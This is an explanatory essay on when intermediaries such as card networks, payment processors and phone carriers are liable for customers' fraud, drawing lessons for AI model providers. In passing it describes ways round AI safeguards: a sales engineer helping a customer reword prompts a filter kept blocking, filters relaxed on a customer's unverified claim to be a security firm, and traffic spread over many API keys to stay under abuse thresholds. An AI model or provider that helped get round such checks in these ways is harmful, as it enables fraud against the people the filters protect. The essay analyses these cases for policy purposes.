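Perfect 10, the publisher that sued Amazon over image search, also alleged that websites in several countries were selling its photographs. Many of the sites had no physical presence in the United States, which made them hard to sue, so Perfect 10 sued Visa, MasterCard, a bank and two processing companies instead. It said it had repeatedly notified the companies about more than 240 sites. The companies admitted receiving some of the notices but did not act on them. The trial court dismissed the case before hearing any evidence, and the Ninth Circuit affirmed two to one.

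Judge Milan Smith, writing for the majority, accepted, as a court must at that stage, that the sites were infringing, that the companies knew it, and that they could have stopped processing the payments. Those facts would have allowed the case to proceed under the simplest form of the knowledge-and-ability rule. But Smith ruled for the companies because he thought they contributed too little to the infringement and had too little control over it.

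On contributory infringement, Smith reasoned that a site infringes by copying, altering, displaying or distributing pictures, and it can do all of these without being paid. No stolen pictures passed through the card companies' systems, and nobody used a card to find them. The same court had just held that Google could be liable if it failed to take "simple measures", because its search results led people straight to the pictures. Card payments encouraged infringement by making it more profitable, which Smith counted as an extra step in the causal chain. A site without a card account could still give the pictures away and make money from advertising.

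He made a similar argument about control. A company that refuses to process payments can only "withdraw a financial carrot", and the site can go on copying. He also worried that if card companies were liable, a merchant could send them false notices about a competitor, and the companies might refuse to handle any purchase that looked legally risky.

Judge Alex Kozinski dissented, and his account of how an online sale works was better than the majority's. The site delivers the picture only after the payment goes through, so payment is part of the sale, and copyright law covers distribution by sale. He compared the card companies to the person who carries the money in a drug deal. He also thought it didn't matter that the sites might find another way to get paid, since almost any helper can be replaced. The Ninth Circuit had held a flea market's operator liable even though the pirates there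 could have sold by mail order instead. Google was replaceable too, since people who couldn't find a picture through it could have used Yahoo.

To find control, Kozinski required a contractual right to stop serving the merchant and the practical ability to limit the infringement by doing so. The card companies had both. He also used the contractual requirement to answer the majority's worry about suits against electricity companies, which as far as he knew had no right to cut off a customer for using power illegally.

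*Cox* has since settled the dispute about contribution in copyright cases. Card companies that merely process payments don't encourage infringement, and their service has obvious lawful uses. The dispute about control still matters for vicarious liability. Smith's reasoning on control helps a model provider less than it helped Visa, because he stressed that nothing infringing passed through the card companies' computers, whereas every request a downstream agent sends to a model passes through the provider's.

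His point about alternatives is more useful to a model provider. In 2007, a website selling pictures had very few substitutes for Visa and MasterCard, while an operator today can often switch to another model. Kozinski would presumably reply that switching takes time and money, so cutting off access still limits the harm. That is probably true for an agent sending millions of scam emails, but less so for one making a single fraudulent transfer.

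### When the payment company gets involved

In 2010, a federal trial judge in New York reached a different result. The operators of TheBagAddiction.com had admitted selling counterfeit Gucci bags. Gucci then sued Frontline and Woodforest, which processed the site's card payments, and Durango, the broker that had introduced the site to them. The judge refused to dismiss the complaint and held that all three might be liable for contributory trademark infringement, according to Proskauer's *Credit Card Services Firms with Knowledge of Sales of Infringing Merchandise* (2010).

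Gucci alleged that Woodforest, a bank, had looked closely at the site. According to *Payment Service Providers May Be Liable for Counterfeit Website Sales*, on Eric Goldman's blog, an employee allegedly completed an "Internet Merchant Review Checklist", and the bank printed and filed pages showing counterfeit bags. It also had employees make test purchases and ask for refunds, and it received paperwork about the bags whenever a buyer disputed a charge. Gucci also alleged that Durango, the broker, sought out merchants selling "replica products" and helped the site add a box for buyers to tick to confirm they knew the bags were replicas, so that fewer of them would dispute the charge.

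In *Gucci America, Inc. v. Frontline Processing Corporation et al*, Judge Harold Baer applied the *Inwood* test and distinguished *Perfect 10* because the wrong was selling counterfeits, and the site depended on card payments to sell them. He treated the alleged help from the broker, Durango, as possible inducement, while the case against the two processors rested on knowledge and control. In a later brief, Durango argued that it had never handled the bags and shouldn't have to act as the "trademark police".

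Much of the evidence against Woodforest came from its own vetting. If it had opened the account without looking at the site, Gucci would have had to prove wilful blindness instead. A model provider that asks operators to describe their product before granting them access would create the same kind of record.

The claims against Visa over Pornhub have moved towards the same distinction between ordinary service and special help. Serena Fleites says a boyfriend coerced her into sending him nude videos in her early teens and put them on Pornhub. In 2021 she sued Visa and Pornhub's owner, MindGeek, under laws including the federal trafficking statute, which lets victims sue some of those who benefit from trafficking. In 2007, Kozinski had argued that card companies could police merchants, citing as evidence that nobody saw card sales of child pornography.

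In July 2022, Judge Cormac Carney of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California kept Visa in a lawsuit claiming that it profited from a Pornhub video of a child (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Visa's Motion to Dismiss*, 2022). Visa had argued that the suit would upend its industry, according to American Banker's *Visa must face claims it profited from Pornhub video of child*. Carney replied that Visa was being asked only to stop serving one merchant that it allegedly knew was breaking the law, not to police billions of transactions. In reasoning very close to the knowledge-and-ability rule, he was willing to infer, before any evidence had been exchanged, that Visa meant to help MindGeek, Pornhub's owner, because it knew what was happening and kept providing the service.

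In *We do not tolerate the use of our network for illegal activity*, Visa's chief executive, Alfred Kelly (2022), wrote that the company strongly disagreed. Visa and Mastercard nevertheless suspended card payments to MindGeek's advertising arm that year. They had already blocked their cards on Pornhub itself in December 2020, after a *New York Times* column about Fleites. These actions show that Visa was able to cut MindGeek off, whatever it knew.

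The inference from knowledge to intent didn't last. Judge Wesley Hsu, who took over the case, dismissed every claim against Visa in September 2025. Buchalter's *Fleites v. Visa Inc* (2025) explains that the complaint hadn't established that Visa was liable as a direct beneficiary of trafficking. Konnath's *Visa Defeats Claims It Profited From Child Porn, For Now* (2025) reports that Hsu let Fleites try again.

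The new complaint alleged that Visa not only continued to serve MindGeek but also had an agreement with it that "minimizes the visibility of illegal conduct" (McGrady, 2026, in *Court*). According to Riverfront Times' *Visa Must Stay in the Pornhub Lawsuit*, the plaintiffs also say that Visa and its member banks sometimes suggested changes to words and descriptions connected with illegal content. On 9 July 2026, Hsu held that these allegations were enough for the case against Visa to continue because they described Visa singling out one merchant and advising it on how to avoid regulators' attention.

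The surviving federal claim is for conspiracy, according to the Daily Journal's *Visa must face trafficking conspiracy claims over Pornhub payments*. Payments Dive reports that a California unfair competition claim also survived, while Judge Hsu dismissed a separate civil conspiracy claim for good. Visa faces 14 related cases. The two sides asked the judge to give Visa until 8 September to answer the complaint. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

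Hsu dismissed the claims against some of MindGeek's lenders that summer. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Granting CB Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) dismissed the claims against the investment firm Colbeck and its affiliates. For another group of lenders, Hsu found that the plaintiffs hadn't shown a direct enough connection between the loans and the illegal conduct, Riverfront Times reports.

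A California appeals court had drawn a similar line in a case about an illegal online lottery, though lawyers can no longer cite the opinion. The court found one payment company potentially liable because its representative had assured the lottery site that the company had a "stronger stomach" than other processors. Comparable evidence against a model provider would show that a sales engineer helped a large customer reword prompts that the filter kept blocking, or that an email exempted the customer from the usage policy.

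### The Telemarketing Sales Rule

In 1995, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted the Telemarketing Sales Rule, which regulated sellers and prohibited anyone from assisting certain deceptive practices in telephone sales (FTC, 1995). Section 310.3(b) forbids giving "substantial assistance or support" to a seller or telemarketer while knowing, or consciously avoiding knowing, that it is breaking specified parts of the rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The rule still appeared in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the code, in July 2026 (*Telemarketing Sales Rule*).

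The FTC therefore has to show that the seller broke the rule, that the helper gave substantial assistance, and that the helper knew or consciously avoided knowing. Conscious avoidance is close to wilful blindness, so a processor that was merely careless isn't liable under this clause. The clause doesn't separately require the ability to prevent harm. That condition would add little, because a company that is supplying assistance can normally stop.

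Justice Thomas's main objection in *Cox* doesn't apply here either, because when Congress authorised the rule in 1994, it expressly allowed the FTC to cover people who assist deceptive telemarketing.

In 2020, the processor First Data Merchant Services paid $40 million to settle FTC charges under the rule. The FTC alleged that a sales company working for First Data had opened accounts for scammers under false names, and that First Data ignored repeated warnings from its employees, banks and others. The industry calls these false names shell merchants. They make one business look like several, so each account has fewer complaints and can be replaced when a bank closes it.

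A smaller case from 2025 more closely resembles an API chain. Paddle, a British company that handles sales for software firms, paid $5 million to settle charges that it processed payments for tech-support schemes, which frightened people into buying repairs their computers didn't need. Paddle ran its clients' sales through its own merchant accounts, so the banks further up the chain dealt with Paddle rather than with its clients. An operator that resells model access hides its customers from the model provider in the same way. Both companies settled, so neither case produced a ruling on how many warning signs amount to conscious avoidance.

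The clause applies to any "person", not only to payment companies, so it could in principle cover a model provider that kept serving an operator after learning that the operator's voice agent was phoning pensioners with a fraudulent sales pitch. It wouldn't cover most frauds that an agent carries out entirely by email.

### Chargeback thresholds

Card networks act against merchants that receive too many chargebacks, without waiting for proof of fraud. Mastercard divides the number of chargebacks a merchant receives in a month by the number of its card transactions in the previous month. A merchant with at least 100 chargebacks and a ratio of at least 1.5% counts as excessive, and a stricter category begins at 300 chargebacks and 3%. The acquiring bank pays penalties that grow if the problem continues, and it usually passes them on to the merchant.

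Visa combined its separate fraud and dispute programmes in 2025. It now adds fraud reports to disputes and divides the total by the number of settled transactions. The limit for merchants started at 2.2% and fell to 1.5% in the United States and several other regions in April 2026. It applies only to merchants with at least 1,500 reports and disputes a month.

The minimum counts keep a small shop from being flagged over three chargebacks, but they also explain why fraudulent businesses use shell merchants. A fraudulent business with 10,000 sales and 400 chargebacks a month has a ratio of 4%, which would put it in Mastercard's stricter category. If it spreads its sales evenly over five shell companies, each has 80 chargebacks on 2,000 sales. The ratio is still 4%, but none reaches the minimum of 100. A network can catch this only if somebody works out that the five companies are one business.

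A high chargeback ratio can also be misleading. Perfect 10 had been a First Data customer until 2001, when First Data closed its account because its chargebacks exceeded the contractual limit. Perfect 10 said that hackers had temporarily inflated the figure, and that First Data knew this but put Perfect 10 on an industry-wide blacklist anyway. The Ninth Circuit rejected those claims because Perfect 10 had sued too late, so no court decided whether its account was true.

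For API accounts, the obvious equivalent would be complaints per thousand end users, or the share of an account's requests that the provider's filter flags. Neither is as good a signal as a chargeback. A cardholder sees the charge on a statement and can dispute it with a bank, and the transaction identifies the merchant. Someone defrauded by a downstream agent may not know that AI was involved, let alone whose model it was. The share of flagged requests doesn't depend on victims, but it depends partly on what the filter flags, so a security firm that writes fake phishing emails to train a client's staff might have a higher share than a real criminal.

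A ratio is also a poor measure of rare and serious harm. Twenty requests about making a weapon would barely change the ratio for an operator with a million requests about recipes. Thresholds would suit spam and mass fraud better, where there are many small losses. A provider that used them would have to count by customer, since an operator can spread its traffic over many API keys just as a fraudster spreads sales over shell companies. It would also need a complaints channel that people who aren't the operator's customers could find.

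If a provider had to investigate an account within, say, two days of its passing a published limit, courts would also have less need to decide when an unread flag becomes knowledge. Banks have a separate duty to file suspicious activity reports with the government, but exceeding a chargeback limit leads directly to action against the merchant.

Zelle, a US network for sending money between bank accounts, has no comparable process for reversing a payment when the buyer is unhappy with it. New York's attorney general accuses its operator, Early Warning Services, of leaving out basic safeguards even though it knew fraud was widespread. On 20 July 2026, a New York judge let nearly all the claims proceed, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *New York Court Refuses to Dismiss Attorney General's Sweeping Fraud Case* (2026). The complaint is about how the whole network works, so the state may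 be able to win by showing that the company knew about fraud in general, which would not have been enough against eBay.

### Lawful businesses that lose their accounts

Smith's prediction that nervous payment companies would turn away risky but lawful customers has some support. In 2013, the US Department of Justice began Operation Choke Point, an investigation of banks and processors that handled payments for fraudulent merchants. Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina paid $1.2 million to settle one of the resulting cases. The department said that it was pursuing fraud, not lawful businesses, but payday lenders and gun dealers said that banks were closing their accounts.

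Both sides may have been right. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator, had published a list of high-risk merchant types that included ammunition sales and pornography alongside Ponzi schemes. It withdrew the list in 2014, and the Justice Department ended the operation in 2017. A bank that earned little from a payday lender would find it easier to close the account than to pay someone to find out whether the lender was honest.

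In August 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on fair banking that cited Operation Choke Point. It told regulators to remove "reputation risk" from their guidance to banks and to look for banks that had refused customers because of their politics, religion or lawful business. The FTC then warned Visa in a letter that cutting people off from financial services may be illegal if it goes against their reasonable expectations or causes unjustified harm they couldn't reasonably avoid. A payment company may therefore face FTC action for dropping a merchant as well as for keeping one.

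Riverfront Times expects the *Fleites* ruling to make the problem worse for people who sell lawful adult material. It argues that small independent creators will be hurt most, because a processor may see the same legal risk in them as in a company the size of MindGeek.

Two online game shops faced this kind of pressure in July 2025, after an Australian campaign group, Collective Shout, called on payment companies to stop processing payments for shops that sold games depicting rape and incest. Valve removed a number of adult games from its shop, Steam, and banned content that might break the rules of its payment processors, card networks or banks. Itch.io, a smaller rival, hid all its adult games from search.

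Mastercard said that it hadn't evaluated any game or required any restrictions, and that it allowed all lawful purchases but expected merchants to keep out unlawful ones. Valve replied that Mastercard had never spoken to it directly but had spoken to the processors and their banks, and that the processors had then cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that could damage its brand. Both accounts could be accurate, since a network can make a broad rule and leave other companies in the payment chain to decide how it applies to a particular game.

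The removals are weaker evidence about the knowledge-and-ability rule than Operation Choke Point is, because many of the games were lawful and the pressure was mostly about reputation. But if a reseller closes an operator's account and cites a model provider's policy, the operator could have just as much trouble finding out who made the decision. About a week after hiding the games, itch.io began restoring the free ones to its search results, because those involved no payment company.

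## Phone carriers and illegal robocalls

For most of the twentieth century, a US phone company could rarely refuse a caller because it was a common carrier, a business that has to serve anyone who pays the going rate. Frieden, a communications scholar at Penn State, explains that in exchange, carriers didn't have to monitor what passed over their lines and had limited liability for it.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone networks, allowed an exception that made a carrier liable for illegal traffic if it was heavily involved, or if it had "actual notice of an illegal use" and failed to take steps to stop it. Law360's *How 'Common Carrier' Defense Applies To TCPA Class Actions* (2015) traces the test to FCC orders of 1987, on obscene material, and 1992, on junk faxes. The notice condition is the knowledge-and-ability rule, but it requires actual knowledge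 rather than constructive knowledge (what the carrier should have known). A carrier that asked its customers no questions was therefore safe under it until somebody complained.

Cheap internet calling made this test much less useful. A robocall is a call that a machine dials or that plays a recorded or artificial voice. Many are lawful, such as a pharmacy's prescription reminder, but scammers use the same software, which can place thousands of calls a minute and display a false number. Each call passes through several companies. The originating provider, whose customer placed the call, hands it to one or more intermediate providers, and the terminating provider rings the victim's phone. Each company normally deals only with its neighbours in the chain. By the time a complaint reaches the originating provider, the only one that knows the caller, the caller may have moved on.

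### The present rules

In the last days of 2020, the FCC (2021) adopted an order that gave providers three new duties: to answer requests to trace a call, to act when the FCC notified them of illegal traffic, and to stop their own customers from placing illegal calls. TransNexus, a call-software company, titled its summary of the order *FCC—Telcos can’t be dumb pipes for robocalls*. Later orders widened the duties, most of which are now in section 64.1200(n) of the FCC's rules.

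A traceback follows a suspicious call back to the provider where it originated. According to TransNexus' *Robocall traceback cooperation now required in the U.S*, the Industry Traceback Group, a private body under FCC oversight, opens a case after a complaint from a consumer, a phone company, a regulator or the police. Each company records in an online portal which company handed it the call, and the group then asks that company the same question, until it reaches the originating provider. In 2023, the FCC gave every provider 24 hours to answer, a deadline that had previously applied only to the companies that bring foreign calls into the country. *For Providers*, a page by USTelecom, the trade association that runs the group, puts the average traceback at about three days, though some companies answer automatically within seconds.

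The duty to block begins when an official notice identifies particular traffic. An originating provider must then investigate and block the calls if they are illegal. A company further along the chain must promptly tell the FCC who handed it the calls and, if it can, take lawful steps against the calls. If a provider ignores its notice, the FCC can order connected companies to stop accepting its calls. Judge Smith worried in *Perfect 10 v. Visa* that businesses would send false notices about their competitors. There is less reason to fear that here, because the notice comes from a government agency. The notice is also dated, so there is less room for dispute about when the company knew.

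The know-your-customer rule applies before anyone has complained. An originating provider must take "affirmative, effective measures" to keep new and renewing customers from placing illegal calls. The FCC didn't specify which measures to use, but said they must actually restrict illegal calling, so a provider that only collects and files identity documents hasn't necessarily complied.

Since January 2024, the know-your-upstream-provider rule has similarly required every provider to take "reasonable and effective steps" to ensure that its immediate upstream provider, the company that hands it calls, isn't using it to carry a high volume of illegal traffic.

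Providers must also vouch for the caller ID under a set of technical standards called STIR/SHAKEN. The originating provider attaches a digital signature to the call and grades it A, B or C. It gives an A if it knows the customer and knows that the customer may use the number displayed, a B if it knows the customer but not whether they may use the number, and a C if it can confirm neither. The system works only on internet-based phone networks. The grade does not depend on whether the call is lawful, so a scammer who rents a number properly can get an A.

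Finally, each provider must file a certification and a plan for preventing illegal calls with the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database. Other providers may accept calls only from providers with a filing there, so removal cuts a provider off from the US phone network. The database had 10,872 filings in April 2026, according to the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026).

The rules require phone carriers to be more certain before blocking a call when a mistake would do more damage. Carriers can use call-analysis software to decide which ordinary calls to block, but they may not block a 911 call unless they know "without a doubt" that it is unlawful.

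### From waiting for notice to looking

A provider can break the know-your-customer rule without knowing about the scam, because the FCC can ask what a proper check would have found. This standard is close to constructive knowledge, and it is hard to apply for the same reason, which is that it requires deciding what a reasonable company would have done.

The FCC proposed to fine Telnyx, an internet phone company, more than $4 million after two new customers used its service to place about 1,800 calls in the name of a fictitious FCC fraud team, some of them to FCC employees. Telnyx objected that the commission was punishing it for unreasonable checks without ever having explained what reasonable checks were, according to TCPAWorld (2026), a blog on telemarketing law.

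In its *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (April 2026), the FCC asks whether phone providers should have to collect and verify each customer's name, physical address, government identification number and a second phone number, and keep the records for four years after the customer leaves. High-volume customers would also have to say what they want the service for. The notice lists warning signs, including a virtual office given as a street address, a brand-new website and payment in cryptocurrency. The FCC proposes a base fine of $2,500 per illegal call and asks whether providers that meet the new standards should have a safe harbour from enforcement.

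A second proposal, adopted in May, would require phone companies to do more to police their upstream providers. A company would have to collect and verify information about each one, review its compliance record, monitor its traffic and cut it off when the evidence warrants it. The company would also have to run call analysis continuously and look into any sign of illegal calls on "a timely basis". The FCC asked whether to set a deadline of 30 days. The proposal would delete the words "high volume" from the rule, so the duty would cover every illegal call.

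The FCC said it no longer trusted the flexible version because phone companies earn money from traffic, and some took any customer that paid. ZipDX, a conferencing company that tracks robocalls, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had analysed, and 45 carriers for 90%. If those figures are roughly right for the whole network, the companies that kept connecting to those carriers didn't face a hard detection problem. The National Consumer Law Center gave the example of SK Teleco, a provider whose scam calls had led to numerous tracebacks. The companies next in the chain repeatedly learned from these tracebacks where the calls came from, but went on carrying them. They knew of a specific offender, could have disconnected it and already had a duty to act, but the duty alone didn't make them do it.

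The May proposal also deals with wrongful disconnections. A company's decision to refuse a provider would have to be objectively reasonable, partly to stop companies from using the rule against competitors. A company that met this standard would be safe from liability under the FCC's rules. Before disconnecting an existing upstream provider, the company would have to give five business days' notice and explain its findings. The adult game sellers in the payment disputes of 2025 had no right to an explanation. However, the notice period would give a fraudulent provider five more business days to send calls.

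Neither proposal appears to have become a final rule by early December 2026. In September, Oregon's attorney general and 48 others urged the FCC to require stricter checks. *Attorney General Rayfield Pushes FCC to Stop Phone Companies from Looking the Other Way* (Nguyen, 2026) quotes him arguing that a company that profits from routing calls has a responsibility to know who it does business with.

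### The fake Biden calls

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, telling them to save their vote for November. The call was a deepfake, a recording made with AI to imitate him.

Steve Kramer, a political consultant then working for the campaign of Dean Phillips, one of Biden's opponents, was behind the calls. The campaign denied any knowledge of them. Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician, told NBC News that Kramer had paid him $150 to make the recording, and that he had made it with software from ElevenLabs, which sells AI voices. CyberScoop reports that Kramer hired Life Corporation, a Texas marketing firm, which sent the calls through the phone company Lingo Telecom. Lingo told the FCC that it had transmitted 3,978 of the calls, while the authorities put the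 total at about 9,581.

The caller ID showed a number that belonged to a different political consultant. Lingo graded the calls A, which made other phone companies less likely to spot the false number, according to RCR Wireless' *Settlement includes "historic" compliance plan, FCC says* (2024). Lingo relied on its 16 years of business with Life Corporation, its past research on the company, and the company's assurance that it identified its own clients and verified their numbers, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. When the FCC announced its case, it said that Lingo had made no effort to check whether the caller ID was accurate. Lingo knew Life Corporation reasonably well, but it didn't know who Life Corporation's client was or whether that client could use the number.

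The Industry Traceback Group traced the calls to Lingo, which named Life Corporation as its customer. New Hampshire's attorney general announced Life Corporation's role on 6 February, about two weeks after the calls. The public learned of Carpenter and Kramer later that month, when Carpenter spoke to NBC. A traceback can identify the customer that put a call on the network, but the process includes no step for identifying who made the recording.

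In May 2024, the FCC proposed a $2 million penalty against Lingo for grading the calls wrongly after failing to use reasonable know-your-customer procedures. Lingo settled for $1 million in August. In the settlement, the FCC (2024) said that false grades undermine years of work on caller ID. According to the trade publication Telecompetitor, the settlement lets Lingo give a call an A only if Lingo itself supplied the number. It also requires Lingo to confirm each customer's identity and line of business from independent records, and to carry traffic only from upstream providers that have strong safeguards and answer traceback requests. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024, and a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in June 2025.

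This harm involved both an AI supplier and a phone company, and each could see only part of it. ElevenLabs' software generated the imitation of Biden's voice, but the company couldn't see the call list or the false caller ID. Lingo had the caller ID but had no reason to listen to the message. Under the old actual-notice test, the FCC would have needed to show that someone had warned Lingo and that Lingo had continued anyway. In 2024 it didn't have to, because Lingo had a duty to check the number before vouching for it.

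ElevenLabs had no comparable duty, because the FCC's caller ID rules cover phone companies. Bloomberg reported that ElevenLabs suspended the account behind the recording after a voice-security firm linked the audio to the company's software. Within weeks, ElevenLabs also began blocking attempts to clone the voices of presidential candidates. That measure would probably have stopped Carpenter, or at least sent him to another supplier. ElevenLabs didn't need to know anything about him to adopt it, so a knowledge-and-ability rule that required specific knowledge would not have required the most useful step the company could have taken.

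### Enforcement since then

In August 2025, the FCC removed more than 1,200 providers from the database, its largest removal. It had warned roughly 2,400 companies in December 2024 that their filings were deficient. These were mostly paperwork failures, which are much easier to prove than knowledge of a scam. However, a company that won't complete a form may not be checking its customers either.

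Other removals had more to do with conduct. In November 2026, the FCC cut off eight providers that failed to answer multiple traceback requests and gave the rest of the industry two days to stop accepting their calls, according to Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026). Law360's *FCC Boots Call Provider From US Networks Over Robocalls* reports that the FCC also blocked a Denver company that never satisfactorily explained to the agency how it would prevent illegal calls. The FCC did not have to prove in either case what the provider knew about a particular call. Earlier, in July, Voximplant, a platform for voice and video calls, settled an FCC investigation into whether it had followed the mitigation rules, according to the National Law Review's *FCC and 49 State Attorneys General Dial Up Attention on Robocall Compliance* (2026).

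The largest state case is against Avid Telecom, an internet phone company in Arizona. In May 2023, 49 attorneys general sued it over what the Arizona Attorney General's *Court Rejects Avid Telecom’s Attempts to Dismiss Illegal Robocalls Case* describes as billions of illegal robocalls. They allege that the Industry Traceback Group told Avid at least 329 times that it was carrying suspected illegal calls. This is stronger evidence of knowledge than there was against Cox, because in each traceback the group asked Avid which customer had sent a particular call.

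In *State of Arizona v. Michael D Lansky L.L.C*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona refused to dismiss the case against Avid. The claims include violations of the Telemarketing Sales Rule, which is also the source of the conscious-avoidance test for payment companies. More than three years after filing, the two sides were still exchanging evidence. In July 2026, the court refused to let Avid question Maryland separately from the states leading the case, according to *DISCOVERY DENIED!*, a post by the pseudonymous legal blogger The Dame (2026). No court has decided whether the tracebacks made Avid liable.

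Other cases have left the same question open because they ended in settlements or default judgments. XCast Labs, another internet phone company, settled in January 2024 with federal authorities, who said they had warned it several times. Insurance Journal's *FTC Reaches Settlement With XCast Labs Over Illegal Robocalls* (2024) reports XCast's reply that it had admitted nothing and "agreed to not do what it was already not doing". In August 2026, a federal court in Ohio ordered Aaron Michael Jones, whom TCPAWorld (2026) calls the king of illegal robocalls, to pay $83.7 million together with several associates and telecom companies. That was a default judgment, so nobody had contested the state's account.

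The FCC is also limiting who can get US phone numbers directly. In November 2026, it voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from doing so, according to *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026). Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones* reports that internet phone companies will need new security certifications before they can get numbers directly.

### Has it worked?

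Nobody has shown that the duty to look has reduced illegal robocalls. According to Nguyen's press release for Oregon's justice department, Americans received more than 29.6 billion scam robocalls and texts in 2025 and lost nearly $2 billion to them. The FCC's April proposal cites an estimate of $850 million a year for calling scams. The first loss figure includes texts and the second is for calling scams, so the two don't show a trend.

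YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app, estimates that there were about 58.5 billion US robocalls in 2019, 50.5 billion in 2021 and 52.8 billion in 2024. Those totals include lawful calls, so illegal ones could have fallen while reminders and delivery notices increased. Complaints to the FTC about unwanted calls fell by more than half between 2021 and 2024, which is the best evidence that the rules helped. But complaints may also have fallen because people stopped answering unknown numbers or stopped reporting the calls, and scammers have moved to text messages.

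Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Weighs Efforts to Address Robocalls as Industry Pushes Back* (2026) concludes that the measures have reduced some forms of false caller ID but have not fully stopped scam calls, especially those from overseas or using resold numbers. The grades seem to have done little to separate good calls from bad. TransUnion, a credit-reporting company that also sells caller-identification services, told the FCC that the ten providers ranked as the largest sources of robocalls had given an A to 89.4% of the calls they originated. Some of those grades may have been correct, since a robocaller can have the right to use its number.

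Many providers didn't look for illegal robocalls, so it would be unfair to blame all of this on the idea of a duty to look. Enforcement has been slow, and the rules are still vague because the FCC has only proposed the more detailed versions. The upstream rule has covered every provider only since January 2024.

### Where a model provider differs

AI companies have no equivalent of the phone industry's shared tracing body or its database of companies allowed to connect. Some of the largest share information about threats voluntarily through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, but no member has to refuse a customer that another has banned. If someone splits a fraud between two providers' models, neither provider has to tell the other what it saw. Tracing an AI agent to its owner is even harder, since the agent's actions may carry no record of which model produced them.

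Removing a phone company from the Robocall Mitigation Database doesn't cut off the callers behind it, so a scammer dropped by one provider can apply to another. Companies also come back under new names. ACA International, the debt collectors' trade association, told the FCC that "sanctioned bad actors simply reappearing as new companies" was a recurring problem. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Pushes Federal Government to Improve Robocall Mitigation Database* (November 2026) reports a complaint by 49 attorneys general that the database can't work if nobody checks the filings. The FCC's May proposal would require providers to ask each upstream company about its owners, its former names and whether anyone else had refused it service.

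Even imperfect screening has some effect on illegal robocalls, because every call has to enter the phone network to reach a victim. AI text has no such bottleneck, because a banned operator can switch to an open-weight model. A shared list of banned operators would still keep them from using the strongest closed models, which matters more for a difficult cyberattack than for a simple phishing email.

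Phone companies also monitor differently from model providers. They look mainly for patterns, such as a large share of very short calls or a low answer rate, and don't need to hear what anyone says. A robocaller can avoid detection by mixing in lawful calls, which make its averages look more normal. A model provider can read the request itself, so it can find a single harmful act that would never show up in aggregate statistics, but reading requests intrudes much further on customers' privacy.

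One of the FCC's arguments applies quite well to AI. The FCC wants stricter checks on phone companies than on their customers because the database lists about 11,000 companies, while there are 471 million retail phone connections. A model provider also has far fewer operators than those operators have users. It could reasonably ask resellers and high-volume operators who owns them, what they do and how they handle abuse, without asking the same of everyone who uses a recipe app.

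An AI model provider can make a mistake much like Lingo's. When it relaxes its filters because a customer says it is a security firm that needs to write attack code for testing, the provider is in effect vouching for that customer. If the customer is lying, the provider may not know about the crime that follows, but it knew it was removing a safeguard on the customer's word, and it could have checked.

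## Google's role behind Character.AI

FCC rules require phone carriers to investigate their customers, but people harmed by an AI product usually have to rely on general tort law. One way to sue a company further up the supply chain is to claim that it aided and abetted the harm. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let such a claim proceed against Google over Character.AI, a chatbot app that another company built and ran. Her order is probably the closest a US court has come to deciding when the supplier behind an AI product is liable for the harm the product does.

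### Helping with someone else's wrong

A plaintiff who sues for aiding and abetting must prove that somebody else committed a wrong, that the defendant knew about it, and that the defendant knowingly gave substantial help. Courts often take the details of this test from *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), which Parr (2024) describes in *How Civil Aiding and Abetting Liability for Terrorist Activities Applies to Social Media Companies*. Linda Hamilton lived with Bernard Welch, who went out most evenings to burgle houses. She kept the books for his supposed coin business, deposited buyers' cheques in her own name and falsified tax records. Welch shot and killed Michael Halberstam during one of the burglaries. The appeals court in Washington held Hamilton liable for the death, although she wasn't there and didn't know about it, because she was generally aware of her role in a criminal enterprise and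 knowingly helped it.

To decide whether a defendant's help was substantial, courts consider the nature of the wrong, how much the defendant helped and for how long, whether it was present, its relationship to the wrongdoer, and its state of mind. Strong evidence on one factor can make up for weak evidence on another. A court will more readily infer that the defendant meant to take part if its help was direct and extraordinary. If the help was slight, the plaintiff needs better proof of the defendant's state of mind.

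A plaintiff has to show that the defendant contributed to the wrong, not that it could have prevented the harm. Contribution is normally the harder of the two to show.

### Why Twitter and the gunmakers won

In 2017, ISIS attacked the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. A victim's relatives sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a US statute that covers anyone who aids an act of terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". They alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS used their platforms to recruit and raise money, that their algorithms recommended ISIS videos, and that the companies removed too few of them.

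The Supreme Court ruled for the companies in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) because they hadn't knowingly given the attack substantial help. Nobody disputed that ISIS had committed the attack or that the companies were generally aware of ISIS on their platforms. But ISIS had uploaded videos on the same terms as everyone else, and the algorithms treated them like any others. The relatives didn't allege that the attacker had used social media at all. They alleged that Google had shared advertising revenue with ISIS, which sounds much more like help, but they didn't say how much.

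The complaint that the companies removed too few videos was about inaction. According to Parr, the Court said this argument might have been stronger if the relatives had identified an independent duty in tort to remove the material. Even then, the companies' inaction was too distant from this particular attack.

Two years later, in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, the Court unanimously rejected Mexico's suit against seven American gunmakers. A federal statute protects gunmakers from most suits over crimes committed with their guns, including ordinary negligence suits, so Mexico had to show that the companies had aided and abetted illegal sales. Mexico alleged that they kept supplying dealers who sold guns to cartel traffickers.

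The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reprints much of Justice Elena Kagan's opinion. She had "little doubt" that some dealers sold to traffickers and that the gunmakers knew it, and she accepted that the gunmakers could do more to identify those dealers and cut them off. The gunmakers won even though they had general knowledge of the harm and some ability to prevent it.

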